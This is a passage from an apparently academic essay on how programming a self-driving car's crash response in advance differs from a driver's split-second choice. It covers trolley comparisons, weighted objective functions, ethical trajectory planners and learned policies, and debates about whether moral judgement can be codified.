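# Codifying moral decisions in advance: how programming an artificial agent differs from a human choosing in the moment

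## The driver, the program and the two accepted differences

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions without continuous human input but is not itself morally responsible for them. Johanna Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) gives self-driving cars, trading agents in financial markets, nursebots and robot teachers as examples. Most of these do jobs that people used to do, and in some of those jobs a person occasionally had to choose on the spot who would be harmed. When a machine takes over such a job, people have to decide its response in advance. Philosophers disagree about how much moral difference this makes.

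The usual example is the unavoidable crash, in which every available manoeuvre harms someone or puts someone at serious risk. Better sensors will not eliminate such cases. The transport researcher Noah Goodall pointed out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014) that a car waiting at a red light with vehicles on every side cannot escape a truck whose driver is not looking. When Goodall wrote, Google's test cars had covered about 435,000 miles under close supervision by human drivers. By August 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had passed 200 million driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

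### One crash, told twice

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a self-driving car carrying five people. A heavy oncoming truck suddenly leaves its lane and heads straight for them. A head-on collision will kill all five. The car can avoid it by swerving right onto the pavement, but that will most likely kill an elderly man walking there.

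Suppose one of the five is driving. She sees the truck cross the line and has perhaps a second or two to react. She may brake, freeze, or swerve right without noticing the man on the pavement. If she does notice him, she has no time to ask whether five lives outweigh one, or whether someone who had no part in the danger should have to bear it. Neither she nor anyone else decided beforehand what she would do.

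In an automated car, sensors detect the truck, and software estimates its path and likely weight, calculates what a collision would do to the five passengers, and compares that with the swerve. The software doesn't panic, but its ranking of one dead pedestrian against five dead passengers was set before the journey began. Goodall counts this as a major disadvantage of automated vehicles because a human driver can decide how to crash in real time, whereas a programmer defined the automated car's response "ahead of time", in logic that may be months or years old.

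In a 2021 essay for the London School of Economics, Thoma asks what moral difference it makes to replace human agents with artificial ones, and describes two differences as "generally acknowledged". The first is that "the response to morally difficult situations has to be codified", meaning fixed in advance, for each type of situation, in any form a machine can execute. The second is that people can make considered judgements at the programming stage about what the machine should do, while a driver with no time to deliberate cannot. A considered judgement is one reached in conditions that favour getting it right, such as calm, time, information and no personal stake. The later chapter makes both points about designers, who "have time to reflect" and "have to be explicit about their design choice".

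Designers *have to* codify, because a machine with no instructions and no training does nothing. They *can* also reflect, but they may not. A team that ships a car without discussing pedestrians on pavements has still codified a response to the truck case, without having considered it. So codification could distinguish every program from a driver even if companies mostly waste the opportunity for considered judgement. Thoma treats both differences as common ground, without arguing for them, and moves on to a further difference, which arises because a designer settles many cases at once.

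Comparing the driver with the program also makes it easy to confuse three features of a decision: its form (codified or not), its time (before the event or during it) and its author (one person or many). With self-driving cars all three change together, but in ordinary life they can change separately. A driver who resolves one evening never to swerve onto a pavement has decided in advance and given her decision something like the form of a rule, but she is still its only author. If she drives a bus and the rule comes from the company handbook, the author has changed as well, though she has to carry the rule out and could refuse. A remote operator who takes over a driverless car in trouble makes an uncodified decision in the moment, even though the car normally drives itself.

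It helps to keep form, timing and authorship separate because complaints about crash programming usually concern only one of them. The objection that no rule could cover every accident is about form. The charge that programmers kill in cold blood is about timing, and would apply equally to the driver who made her resolution the night before. The question "Who are they to decide?" is about authorship, so a slower or more flexible program would not answer it.

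### How an automated car chooses

"Programming" suggests a list of instructions: if truck, then swerve. Automated cars mostly work differently. In the modular design, one part of the software turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings, another predicts where each nearby vehicle and person will go, and a planner computes a trajectory for the car itself. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists what goes into the planner's objective function, the formula that scores possible outcomes: distance, passenger comfort, safety, energy use and the probability of a collision. The planner looks for the trajectory with the lowest total cost. In an end-to-end design, by contrast, a trained model goes from raw sensor data to a trajectory, and this approach now dominates the field, according to *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026). One common version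 starts from a fixed stock $\mathcal{T}$ of candidate trajectories, each a sequence of future positions. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the selection rule, which amounts to

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \text{score}(\tau, o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the sensors register at time $t$. In words, the system scores every candidate and sends the best one to the steering and brakes. The score may reflect how closely a trajectory resembles human driving, how safe it is and whether it obeys traffic rules. Engineers used to write such scores by hand, and many systems now learn them from data. Some companies add a check at the end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories and a separate layer on board that verifies them.

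No step in this process carries the label "moral choice". If the car has a priority between passengers and pedestrians, it lies somewhere in the scoring. Goodall's paper shows where, with what he calls a primitive objective function:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible outcomes of a trajectory, $s(x)$ is the severity of an outcome and $P(x \mid X)$ is its probability given that trajectory. The car takes the trajectory with the lowest total.

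For example, suppose that in the truck case staying in lane gives each of the five occupants a 60% chance of dying, while swerving gives the pedestrian a 90% chance and each occupant 2%. If every death has a severity of 1, staying scores 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 and swerving scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, so the car swerves. If the designers think a car should be very reluctant to endanger a bystander for the sake of its passengers, they might give the pedestrian's death a severity of 4. Swerving then scores 3.6 + 0.1 = 3.7, and the car stays in lane. The decision changes at a severity of about 3.2, and the designers could not determine from traffic measurements whether to set the severity above or below that. Goodall makes the same distinction, describing the outcomes and probabilities as technically the hardest part and severity as morally the hardest.

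A weight left at 1 because nobody raised the matter is still a setting, and the car will act on it. This is one reason to accept Nyholm and Smids's claim that declining to program a car for such situations means "knowingly relinquishing" a responsibility to control what happens in traffic. With a learned scorer, however, engineers don't set the weight directly. It is implicit in the training data and in the measures of good driving they chose, and they may not know what it is.

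### The trolley comparison

In 1996, the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance whose makers had to program it either always to put reaching the hospital first, even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. The wider discussion began with Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who suggested in their 2009 book *Moral Machines* that driverless trains might face real versions of the trolley cases. In 2014, Goodall turned to how highly automated vehicles ought to crash, a question on which he knew of no published research. Patrick Lin, one of the first philosophers to write on the subject, extended the trolley comparison to cars.

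A trolley case is a thought experiment with two options and known outcomes, in which saving some people means that others die. In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people think that the bystander may turn the trolley but may not push the man, although either act would kill one person and save five. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make these cases famous, used "the trolley problem" to mean the problem of explaining this difference.

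Nyholm and Smids think the truck case's resemblance to the switch case is misleading, mainly because the decisions are made at different times. Wallach and Allen had written that driverless systems put machines in the position of making "split-second decisions". Nyholm and Smids reply that, strictly speaking, people make the morally most important decision earlier, at the planning stage, and the car implements it in traffic. The person at the switch has to act immediately, whereas the people who program a car are planning for contingencies and have time to consult and revise. On this view, an ordinary driver surprised by a truck is closer to the person at the switch than any programmer is.

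Nyholm and Smids find three broad areas of difference, which they break down into five rows. The table condenses their comparison and adds a last column for the human driver, whom they mention only in passing.

| | Programming a car for accidents | Person in a trolley case | Driver facing the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Groups with different interests | One individual | One individual |
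| When | In advance | On the spot | On the spot |
| What may count | Anything morally relevant | A few stipulated facts | Whatever she notices in a second or two |
| Moral and legal responsibility | Part of the question | Set aside | Part of the question |
| Knowledge of outcomes | Estimates of risk | Certainty | Rough impressions of risk |

Much of the contrast shrinks when the comparison includes a human driver. Uncertainty and responsibility separate the trolley cases from all real traffic, automated or not. The program and the driver differ in who decides and when, and in the wider range of considerations that the extra time allows. Codification does not appear in the table because Nyholm and Smids compare two situations in which humans decide. The form in which the designers then give their decision to a machine is a separate matter.

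The row about knowledge still matters because it limits what designers can borrow from intuitions about trolleys. In the truck case, the car cannot determine what the truck is carrying, whether its driver will brake half a second before impact, or whether the pedestrian will step clear. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people who would refuse to save five people if it meant certainly killing the pedestrian might do so if it meant a 1% risk to his life. Goodall describes another case, in which the difficulty comes from uncertainty. A bus drifts into the path of an automated car on a two-lane bridge. The car can go off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which means a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past. This avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course, but the bus probably won't, and then a severe crash is likely. A programmer can't work out from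 the switch case how to treat this last option.

Nyholm and Smids say it is more realistic to imagine citizens, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and manufacturers negotiating a solution than any single person choosing one. That reads more like a description of how the decision ought to be made, since nothing in the technology stops a manufacturer from setting the weights by itself.

Their claim that the car merely implements an earlier decision also needs qualifying, because "contingency planning" suggests that somebody foresaw the contingency. The designers of the car in the truck case probably never imagined this pavement or this man. They decided how to score trajectories, and the car applied that scoring to a situation nobody had listed, possibly with a result that would have surprised them. Still, no person makes any later decision, so if anyone is answerable for the priority the car acts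 on, it is the people who designed it, approved it or chose to use it. But they decided about a type of case, often without knowing it, which is different from deciding to kill an elderly pedestrian.

Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reviews two reasons some writers give for doubting that the whole discussion is about anything real. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash is also going too fast to make a meaningful choice about it. Rebecca Davnall argues that when people or vehicles are within the braking distance of a car in good order, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Geoff Keeling answers that the cases are idealisations, like the ideal gas law in physics, and are useful for showing what our priorities are. Keeling's answer seems right as far as it goes, but a plainer answer is that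 "always brake, never swerve" is itself a response that people would fix in advance and a machine would carry out. If Davnall is right, it is also a good response, though it does less for the five in the truck case, since the truck keeps coming after their car has stopped.

The program differs from the driver in the form, the time and the author of the decision. The difference in form raises the question of whether rules or trained models can capture what morality requires at all. As for timing, a driver in the last second may not decide anything, and judgements reached in an office may not be better than the ones she would have made. Haste often excuses her, but the designer may have no such excuse. The designer also chooses before anyone knows who the victims will be, which might make the harm easier to justify, and it is unclear whether the distinction between killing and letting die applies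 to such a choice. The difference in author raises the questions of whether the program should carry out the moral judgement of the passenger, the manufacturer or the regulator, and whether it matters that whoever decides does so for every car that runs the same software.

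## What it means to codify a moral choice

Codifying a machine's response, as Thoma says designers have to do, means fixing it in advance in a form the machine can execute. This doesn't require a set of written rules, although the word "codify" suggests one and much of the debate about crash programming has assumed one. Engineers can fix a response in at least four ways, which differ in how much of the moral choice anyone has to write down, or even notice.

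### Rules, weights, training and written principles

In the earlier example, a truck crosses into the path of a car carrying five people, and a man is standing on the pavement to the right. The engineers could write an explicit rule, such as "never drive onto a pavement where someone is standing". Anyone who reads the rule knows that the car will stay off the pavement, provided its sensors have detected the man, whether it carries one passenger or five.

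They could instead put weights in an objective function that has no terms for trucks or pavements. Whether the car swerves would then depend on the weights they chose for deaths and injuries in general and on the probabilities the car estimates at the time.

A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions, produced by training. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) describes one common way to produce it. The car can't observe everything on the road, so its software keeps a probability distribution over the states the road might be in. It picks an action, receives a reward or penalty, and adjusts, over many repetitions, until its choices bring high reward in the long run. Although the policy is learned, someone still has to write the reward, and for a crash that means saying which outcome is better. As Roff puts it, "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help".

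The remaining way is to train a model on written principles. Some developers of large language models train them on a document that describes in ordinary prose how they should behave. A car company could do the same with a sentence like "give special protection to people outside the vehicle". The machine would run a learned policy influenced by this sentence rather than execute the sentence itself, even though it looks like an explicit rule. Only experiments can show how strong the influence is.

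Most driving systems of 2025 and 2026 contain more than one of these. A modular planner with a hand-written objective function still relies on trained networks for many of its predictions, and Waymo runs a separate check on its learned model's output. Research on ethical planning has also moved towards combining methods. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a growing body of work that combines formal control techniques with learning from data.

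Mixing explicit rules with learned models makes it harder to find out what the engineers have codified. Suppose a learned model generates ten trajectories for a vehicle, and a strict check then rejects any that mount an occupied pavement. If all ten do, the check rejects them all, and the outcome depends on whatever fallback the engineers provided. If none do, the check has no effect, and the learned model alone has kept the vehicle off the pavement.

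### What a weight settles

A simpler version of the earlier truck calculation shows what a weight decides. The figures are invented. If the car brakes and stays in its lane, each of the five occupants has a 0.4 risk of death and the pedestrian is safe. If it swerves, the pedestrian has a 0.9 risk of death and the occupants are safe. Let an occupant's death count as 1 and the pedestrian's as $w$. The two costs are

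$$C_{\text{brake}} = 5 \times 0.4 = 2.0, \qquad C_{\text{swerve}} = 0.9\,w$$

and they are equal when $w = 2.0 / 0.9 \approx 2.2$. Below that weight the car swerves, and above it the car brakes.

Leaving $w$ at 1 means taking a position, though a team that would rather not take one will probably choose that value. A weight of 1 means that a man who had no part in the danger has no stronger claim to protection than the people who chose to ride in the car, and plenty of people would deny that. With this weight, the formula favours swerving by a wide margin, 0.9 against 2.0. Removing $w$ from the formula gives the same answers as setting it to 1. Programming the car always to brake also takes a position, because in this case it gives the same result as any weight above 2.2. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, say of driving in general that automated cars distribute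 risk between road users "either explicitly or implicitly", and that a simple heuristic such as hitting the brakes doesn't make the ethical questions go away.

The form of the rule matters as well as the weight. With two occupants, braking carries a penalty of only 0.8, so a car with a weight of 1 stays in its lane, and with three occupants it swerves. At a weight of 3, it would take seven occupants to make it swerve. The explicit rule about pavements applies however many people are on board. The same is true of a lexicographic planner that puts pedestrians first. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* describes this type of planner, which ranks road users by priority and reduces the collision risk of those at the top before that of anyone lower down. An engineer who picks a weighted sum because it is easy to compute has therefore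 already decided that the number of people at risk should affect the choice. The engineer has also chosen an attitude to risk, because the sum ranks options by their average result.

### A planner with more than one principle

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp published a planner, with its code, that weighs several moral principles at once. It samples many possible trajectories and calculates, for each one, the risk to every road user. It then sorts the trajectories by whether they stay below a maximum acceptable risk, and executes the cheapest one in the best available class. A moment later it starts again, so a swerve is really a series of small corrections. In ordinary driving the cost includes comfort and progress towards the destination. When no acceptable trajectory remains, as in the truck case, only risk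 counts:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B\,(J_B - J_R) + w_M\,J_M + w_E\,J_E$$

Each $w$ is a weight. $J_B$ is the average risk to road users on a given trajectory, and $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so it is larger when risk is shared more unequally. $J_M$ depends on the worst harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely. $J_R$ subtracts part of the risk to people responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.

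Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, which is scored from 0 to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the harm scale to American crash reports, using mass, speed, angle and area of impact, and deliberately left out age and gender. They also declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. But the machine must have a number to calculate risk, and they derived it from the probability of an injury at or above a certain severity. This puts death and many non-fatal injuries in one class, so declining to rank them had much the same effect as ranking them equal.

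The invented truck case shows how much depends on such details. If we assign any death a harm of 1 and ignore the truck driver and the responsibility term, the worst possible harm is the same whether the car brakes or swerves, so only average risk and inequality can separate the two options.

| Who counts as a road user | Cost | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six people | Average risk | 0.33 | 0.15 |
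| | Average difference | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| | Sum, equal weights | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| The car and the pedestrian | Average risk | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| | Average difference | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| | Sum, equal weights | 0.60 | 1.35 |

If the planner counts six people, swerving wins very narrowly, and it loses once the weight on equality exceeds the weight on average risk by more than a tenth. If the planner counts the car as a single road user, braking wins easily. Geisslinger and colleagues count a car as one road user when they report their results, which is natural for an engineer because a car is one object with one speed. Here, that would also mean counting five passengers as no more than one.

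Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights on the principles. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the hundred highest risks for each group of road users, those to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while those to the car were slightly higher. But the harm from accidents that occurred in the simulation was about the same under both planners for other road users taken together, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents. They left responsibility out of the test because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. The experiment shows that a planner can apply a formula of this kind and shift risk away from vulnerable people, but it can't show that equal weights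 are right. The researchers don't claim that they are, and want a social consensus to set the weights.

A later group of engineers found another moral choice in the way the planner estimates risk. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that it does so only from the car's own perspective. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may be running little risk by its own calculation, while the other driver, who has hardly seen it, has reason to think otherwise. Their planner computes an egoistic cost $J_e$ from the car's perspective, an altruistic cost $J_a$ from everyone else's, and a collective cost that is the average of the two:

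$$J_c = \frac{J_e + J_a}{2}$$

Over 683 simulated scenarios, minimising the collective cost instead of the egoistic one reduced the risk cost of each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. At one T-junction, the egoistic planner turned left ahead of an approaching car, while the collective planner waited. The purely altruistic planner had the worst total because it put so much risk on the car. The collective planner's gains for other people are large and the added risk to the car is modest, but Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about the car, since models of this barely exist yet. Somebody also had to choose the even split between self and others.

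### Whether such a planner reasons about ethics

The philosopher James Moor drew a distinction that bears on whether a machine with a term for equality differs in kind from one with a rule about pavements. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he calls a machine an implicit ethical agent if its makers have built ethical considerations, usually about safety, into its design. Examples are the alarm that warns pilots when they are close to the ground and the cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in many kinds of situation, and work out a resolution when principles conflict. Moor allowed that engineers might create an explicit agent by training a neural network, and that the difference between the two kinds may sometimes be one of degree. Neither kind needs consciousness or free will, which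 he reserved for "full" ethical agents such as normal adult humans.

Franziska Poszler, who designed the planner with Geisslinger and Lienkamp, classes such cars as explicit ethical agents. In *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024), Poszler argues that companies need to program these decisions in advance so that the systems can make "explicit use of ethical considerations". By contrast, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik hold in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (2018) that a machine that receives a table of numbers and calculates which action maximises utility is only implicitly ethical, however well it calculates. They consider a person who is bad at arithmetic but tries to apply utilitarian principles closer to being an explicit utilitarian.

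Their account seems to fit better. Equality and average risk conflict in the truck case, and the planner applies a trade-off that was fixed in its weights before the car left the factory.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues distinguish explicitly ethical agents from implicitly ethical ones by whether the makers can guarantee the agent's choices. They imagine a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If the manufacturer can prove that the robot will never push the toddler down the stairs, the robot is implicitly ethical. If the manufacturer can show only that the robot takes the danger into account and generally avoids it, the robot may be explicitly ethical. The manufacturer can then guarantee what the robot will consider, but not what it will do. If a machine really did interpret principles on the spot, its designers could codify the considerations in advance but would have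 to leave part of the response open.

### The objection that nobody programs crash rules

Himmelreich also objected in 2018 that trolley cases suit a "top-down" approach, in which engineers program principles for the machine to follow. Artificial intelligence increasingly works "bottom-up", with neural networks that learn their behaviour from data. The crash rules that philosophers devise may therefore not suit the software that engineers build.

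Basl and Behrends develop the objection in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* by comparing machine learning to training a dog. A trainer can't wire the dog's brain to respond to "sit", so the trainer sets up situations in which the dog sits, then rewards it. Similarly, developers who want a certain response to the truck case might have to include such crashes in the training data and label the response they want. Because crashes are rare, time spent on them might make the car worse at ordinary driving, and so more likely to crash.

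Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a company trains its cars only on ordinary driving. The cars have 100 unavoidable crashes a year and handle them badly, killing an average of two people in each, or 200 in all. If the company instead devotes half the training to crashes, the average falls to 1.5 deaths, but the cars drive slightly worse and have 150 such crashes, which kill 225 people. A team that wants to save as many lives as possible will choose the first training programme, even though its cars may sometimes veer into five people to spare one. Basl and Behrends think this choice correctly applies the principle that more lives matter more. They think it is a mistake to apply a verdict about a single trolley case directly to a single crash. They returned to the subject in *Trolleys and Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), where they complain that much ethical writing on artificial intelligence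 pays too little attention to the technology.

The strength of this objection depends on the trade-off between crash training and ordinary driving, which has to be measured. The objection will be strongest when one network does everything, because a company with a separate component for emergencies could change that component without changing the rest of the driving. It also applies less to the planners described above, whose engineers wrote down principles and weights.

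In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), Keeling gives a more general reply to the objection, calling it the Impossible Deliberation Argument and accepting that it defeats one use of trolley cases. Some philosophers have written algorithms that take a crash as input and return the permitted actions. Derek Leben's, for example, compares everyone's chances of survival and selects the action that makes the lowest chance as high as possible. Keeling concedes that cars can't deliberate like this, because the algorithms require top-down programming and knowledge that no car has.

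A decision procedure is a method of deliberating, while a criterion of rightness explains what makes an action right. Utilitarians have long relied on this difference. They can believe that an act is right because of how much good it does, and still advise people to act from gratitude or kindness instead of calculating, if that does more good in practice. Philosophers can likewise tell engineers what matters in a crash, whether that is harm, fairness or responsibility, without specifying how the car's software should make decisions. The engineers can then apply the answer to whatever kind of software they design.

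Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing about training data. The programmers already have a criterion, which is to save the most lives, and the mix of training data is a means of meeting it. So the example supports Keeling's position at least as much as it counts against trolley cases.

It is harder to say how a subtle criterion gets into a trained system. Keeling's example is a principle of Kamm's. Roughly, it may be permissible to kill one person if the event that kills them is itself the saving of a larger number, but not if their death is merely a means to saving the others. Engineers could label simulated crashes by this principle and train a network on the labels. The network might learn the principle, or it might learn something that usually goes with it, such as how sharply the car has to turn. The engineers couldn't tell which from good scores on similar crashes. Keeling's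 distinction shows that ethics remains relevant to trained systems, but the engineers still have to find out whether the car's conduct meets the criterion.

### A code that nobody can read

Suppose a trained network swerves in the truck case, and none of its engineers can explain why. In one sense they have still codified its response, because once training ends and the company freezes the network, its parameters determine how it turns sensor readings into a trajectory. The same readings produce the same trajectory, or the same probability of each trajectory if the software includes a random element. The company can test the network on thousands of simulated truck cases before selling any cars, and retrain it if the results look bad. A human driver's reflexes also come from training, and she may be no more able to explain them, but nobody can test them in that way before she drives.

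Yet Thoma also holds that designers "have to be explicit about their design choice", and that isn't true of a learned policy. A company can train, test and sell a car without anyone there forming a view about bystanders. The company also may not have fixed a response to a *type* of situation, which is how codification is usually understood. A network doesn't have to group situations the way people do. It might swerve away from a truck at noon and brake for the same truck at dusk, because of a shadow that no engineer thought about. Its parameters would determine both responses without setting a single response to "oncoming truck, pedestrian on the pavement". Roff warns that something entirely new may make a learning car act in ways nobody could foresee, and developers can test only a sample of the situations it will meet.

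The team can still learn a good deal from the sample. Suppose they run the invented truck case with different numbers of occupants, and the car brakes for two but swerves for three. If it is behaving as though it had a weight on the pedestrian, that weight lies between about 0.9 and 1.3. Nobody typed the weight in, but once the team has measured it and decided to sell the car anyway, they have chosen it much as they would have by writing it down. A company that doesn't run the test can say it didn't know the weight, though it could have found out fairly cheaply.

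Designers of any kind of machine have to *fix* its response in advance, but they have to *state* that response only if they use explicit rules or weights set by hand. Training on written principles is appealing partly because it might combine a statement anyone can read with a policy flexible enough for situations its authors never imagined.

### Whether written principles govern what a model does

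Moor proposed judging a machine's ethical competence by evidence, and thought the most convincing evidence would probably be the justifications it gave for its decisions. Large language models can now produce fluent justifications on request, but these are weak evidence of competence in a model trained on written principles. If the training text says "protect people outside the vehicle first", the model may well repeat that sentence when someone asks about the truck case. Its answer would show that the training affected what the model writes, without showing how the car would act when the truck appears.

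Dyrkolbotn and colleagues prefer to judge a machine by its behavior, because its inner workings are usually too opaque to inspect. They ask whether a theory of which actions are ethical at least partly predicts what the machine does, and does so better than any other known theory. For the car, the written principle would be one theory, and "it avoids sharp turns" might be another. Both predict that the car will brake in the truck case.

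Testers could distinguish a car governed by the principle from one that merely avoids sharp turns by putting the man in the road ahead and leaving a sharp turn into a wall as the only way to miss him. The first car would turn, and the second would hit him. One such test would not be conclusive, since a third theory might predict both results. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues expect the assessment to be continuous, much as people keep revising their opinions of each other.

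Even a principle that does govern a machine's conduct can have results its authors didn't want. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Moor points out that a robot that took this law literally might have to go out and prevent harm to strangers, though its owners wanted a servant. To find out what a company had codified by training a car on one sentence, an inspector would have to read the sentence and then test the car in a simulator with the truck, the five passengers and the man on the pavement.

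## Whether moral judgement can be written as rules

According to the anti-codifiability thesis, no finite set of rules, applied without judgement, can capture what morality requires. For example, a robot that took Asimov's First Law literally would go off to rescue strangers. Its owners might try to prevent this by adding an exception, but some philosophers think the owners would never finish adding exceptions. If the thesis is true, designers who must codify a machine's responses in advance may be attempting something impossible.

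### Practical wisdom and particularism

The thesis goes back to Aristotle, who held that generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part. A law has to be general, so it will sometimes give the wrong result. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, he calls the correction of such results equity, and compares a fair decision to a builder's lead ruler, which bends to fit the stone. A person who can make such decisions well has practical wisdom, or *phronesis*. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, contrast practical wisdom with good habits and feelings, which are enough in routine situations but don't help anyone work out when to break a rule.

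In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell used the example of kindness to defend a modern version of the thesis. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. But sparing someone's feelings isn't always right, because someone else may have a right to the thing that would upset that person. A kind person must therefore be sensitive to rights as well as feelings. McDowell concludes that virtue is a single sensitivity to what situations require, similar to a capacity for perception. If a person tried to reduce it to rules, however subtle, she would eventually meet a case in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she hadn't changed her mind.

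Suppose a virtuous person misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She has other concerns besides her friends, but she acted on this one because she saw her friend's trouble as the fact that mattered. McDowell denies that she could have ranked her concerns beforehand in a way that would suit every situation. In his view, the friend's trouble "silences" the attractions of the party, so that for the moment they give her no reason to go and she does not weigh them against helping her friend.

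Both of McDowell's denials are a problem for planners that add up weighted costs. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner comes closest to silencing, since it drops comfort and progress when no acceptably safe trajectory remains. But its engineers chose the threshold for "acceptably safe" beforehand, which is the kind of advance ranking that McDowell thinks will sometimes go wrong.

Jonathan Dancy went further and defended an especially radical form of particularism, the view that morality doesn't depend on principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the best-known argument for particularism starts from holism about reasons. On this view, a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but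 it may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive. A reason may also depend on the background, such as whether the audience is in the mood for jokes.

### One solid line and three claims

Suppose engineers give a self-driving car the rule "never cross a solid line". The line keeps drivers out of the oncoming lane where they can't see far enough ahead to use it safely. An ambulance comes up behind the car with its siren on. Parked vehicles leave no room to pull over, but the car could let the ambulance through by briefly crossing the line. The engineers add an exception for ambulances.

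On another day, a cyclist has fallen in the lane and the car has stopped just short of her. An ambulance comes up behind as before, but its driver can't see the cyclist. If the car moves aside, the ambulance could run her over, so its approach, which was earlier a reason to cross the line, is now a reason to stay put. The engineers add a condition about people lying in the road, and another that the oncoming lane must be clear. Then a child appears on the far kerb, watching a ball that has rolled into the empty lane, and it is uncertain whether the lane counts as clear.

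People who say that morality can't be codified may mean any of three things, each with different consequences for the car. The most radical claim is that there are no true moral principles. The solid line example doesn't support a claim that strong. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend principles, point out that holism is compatible with them, because the way a reason changes from case to case may itself follow a pattern. Kant, for instance, arguably thought that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law. Happiness would then count in some cases and not in others, but the principle governing it would be completely general. Dancy replied that if holism were true, such principles would be "cosmic accidents".

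The ambulance's approach also seems to follow a pattern, since it is a reason to make way unless that endangers someone. A planner with no rule about ambulances could get both cases right by predicting where the ambulance would go and counting the danger to the cyclist. Engineers are likely to write rules about things like lines and sirens, whose moral significance changes easily. The moral significance of a risk of death changes much less, at least on the road. So holism is a stronger objection to explicit traffic rules than to an objective function that scores harm.

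A more modest claim is that no finite list of principles is complete. In Richard Holton's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, some principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all. The growing list of exceptions to the solid-line rule looks like an example. But a car only needs to handle roads, and an incomplete list might cover nearly everything that happens there. The missing cases could still be terrible for the people in them, but engineers can estimate how often they occur.

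Many defenders of principles agree with the remaining claim, that nobody can apply a list without judgement. O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism and particularism*, notes that universalists combine principles with judgement, though they have found it as hard as particularists to explain how judgement works. *Virtues and rules* calls attacks on "mechanical" rule-based ethics one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy. The engineers could write a definition of "clear" that mentions children near a ball, but someone or something would still have to apply words in it like "near".

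McDowell takes his deeper argument for this from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, convinced that this continues the series in the same way. The pupil's earlier answers were compatible with this mistake. McDowell thinks people agree on how to continue because they share a sense of what is similar to what, and not because grasping a rule gives them an inner mechanism that guarantees agreement.

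But the argument applies to arithmetic as much as to kindness, and calculators add correctly. People's shared practice may make 1002 the correct answer, but a machine can produce that answer without taking part in the practice. Showing that machines are bad at moral judgement in particular would require a separate argument.

### An argument against autonomous weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, set out to find such a reason. Their subject is weapons that select their own targets, but their first argument would apply to any machine that makes moral choices:

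1. Acting well in morally difficult situations takes moral judgement.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. Machines can only follow code.
4. Therefore machines can't act well in morally difficult situations.

Purves and colleagues leave open what moral judgement requires, which might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions to each other until they agree. They think a programmed computer can have none of these, and they apply this claim to all future artificial intelligence as well as the systems of 2015. They rely partly on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that explicit instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge people act on.

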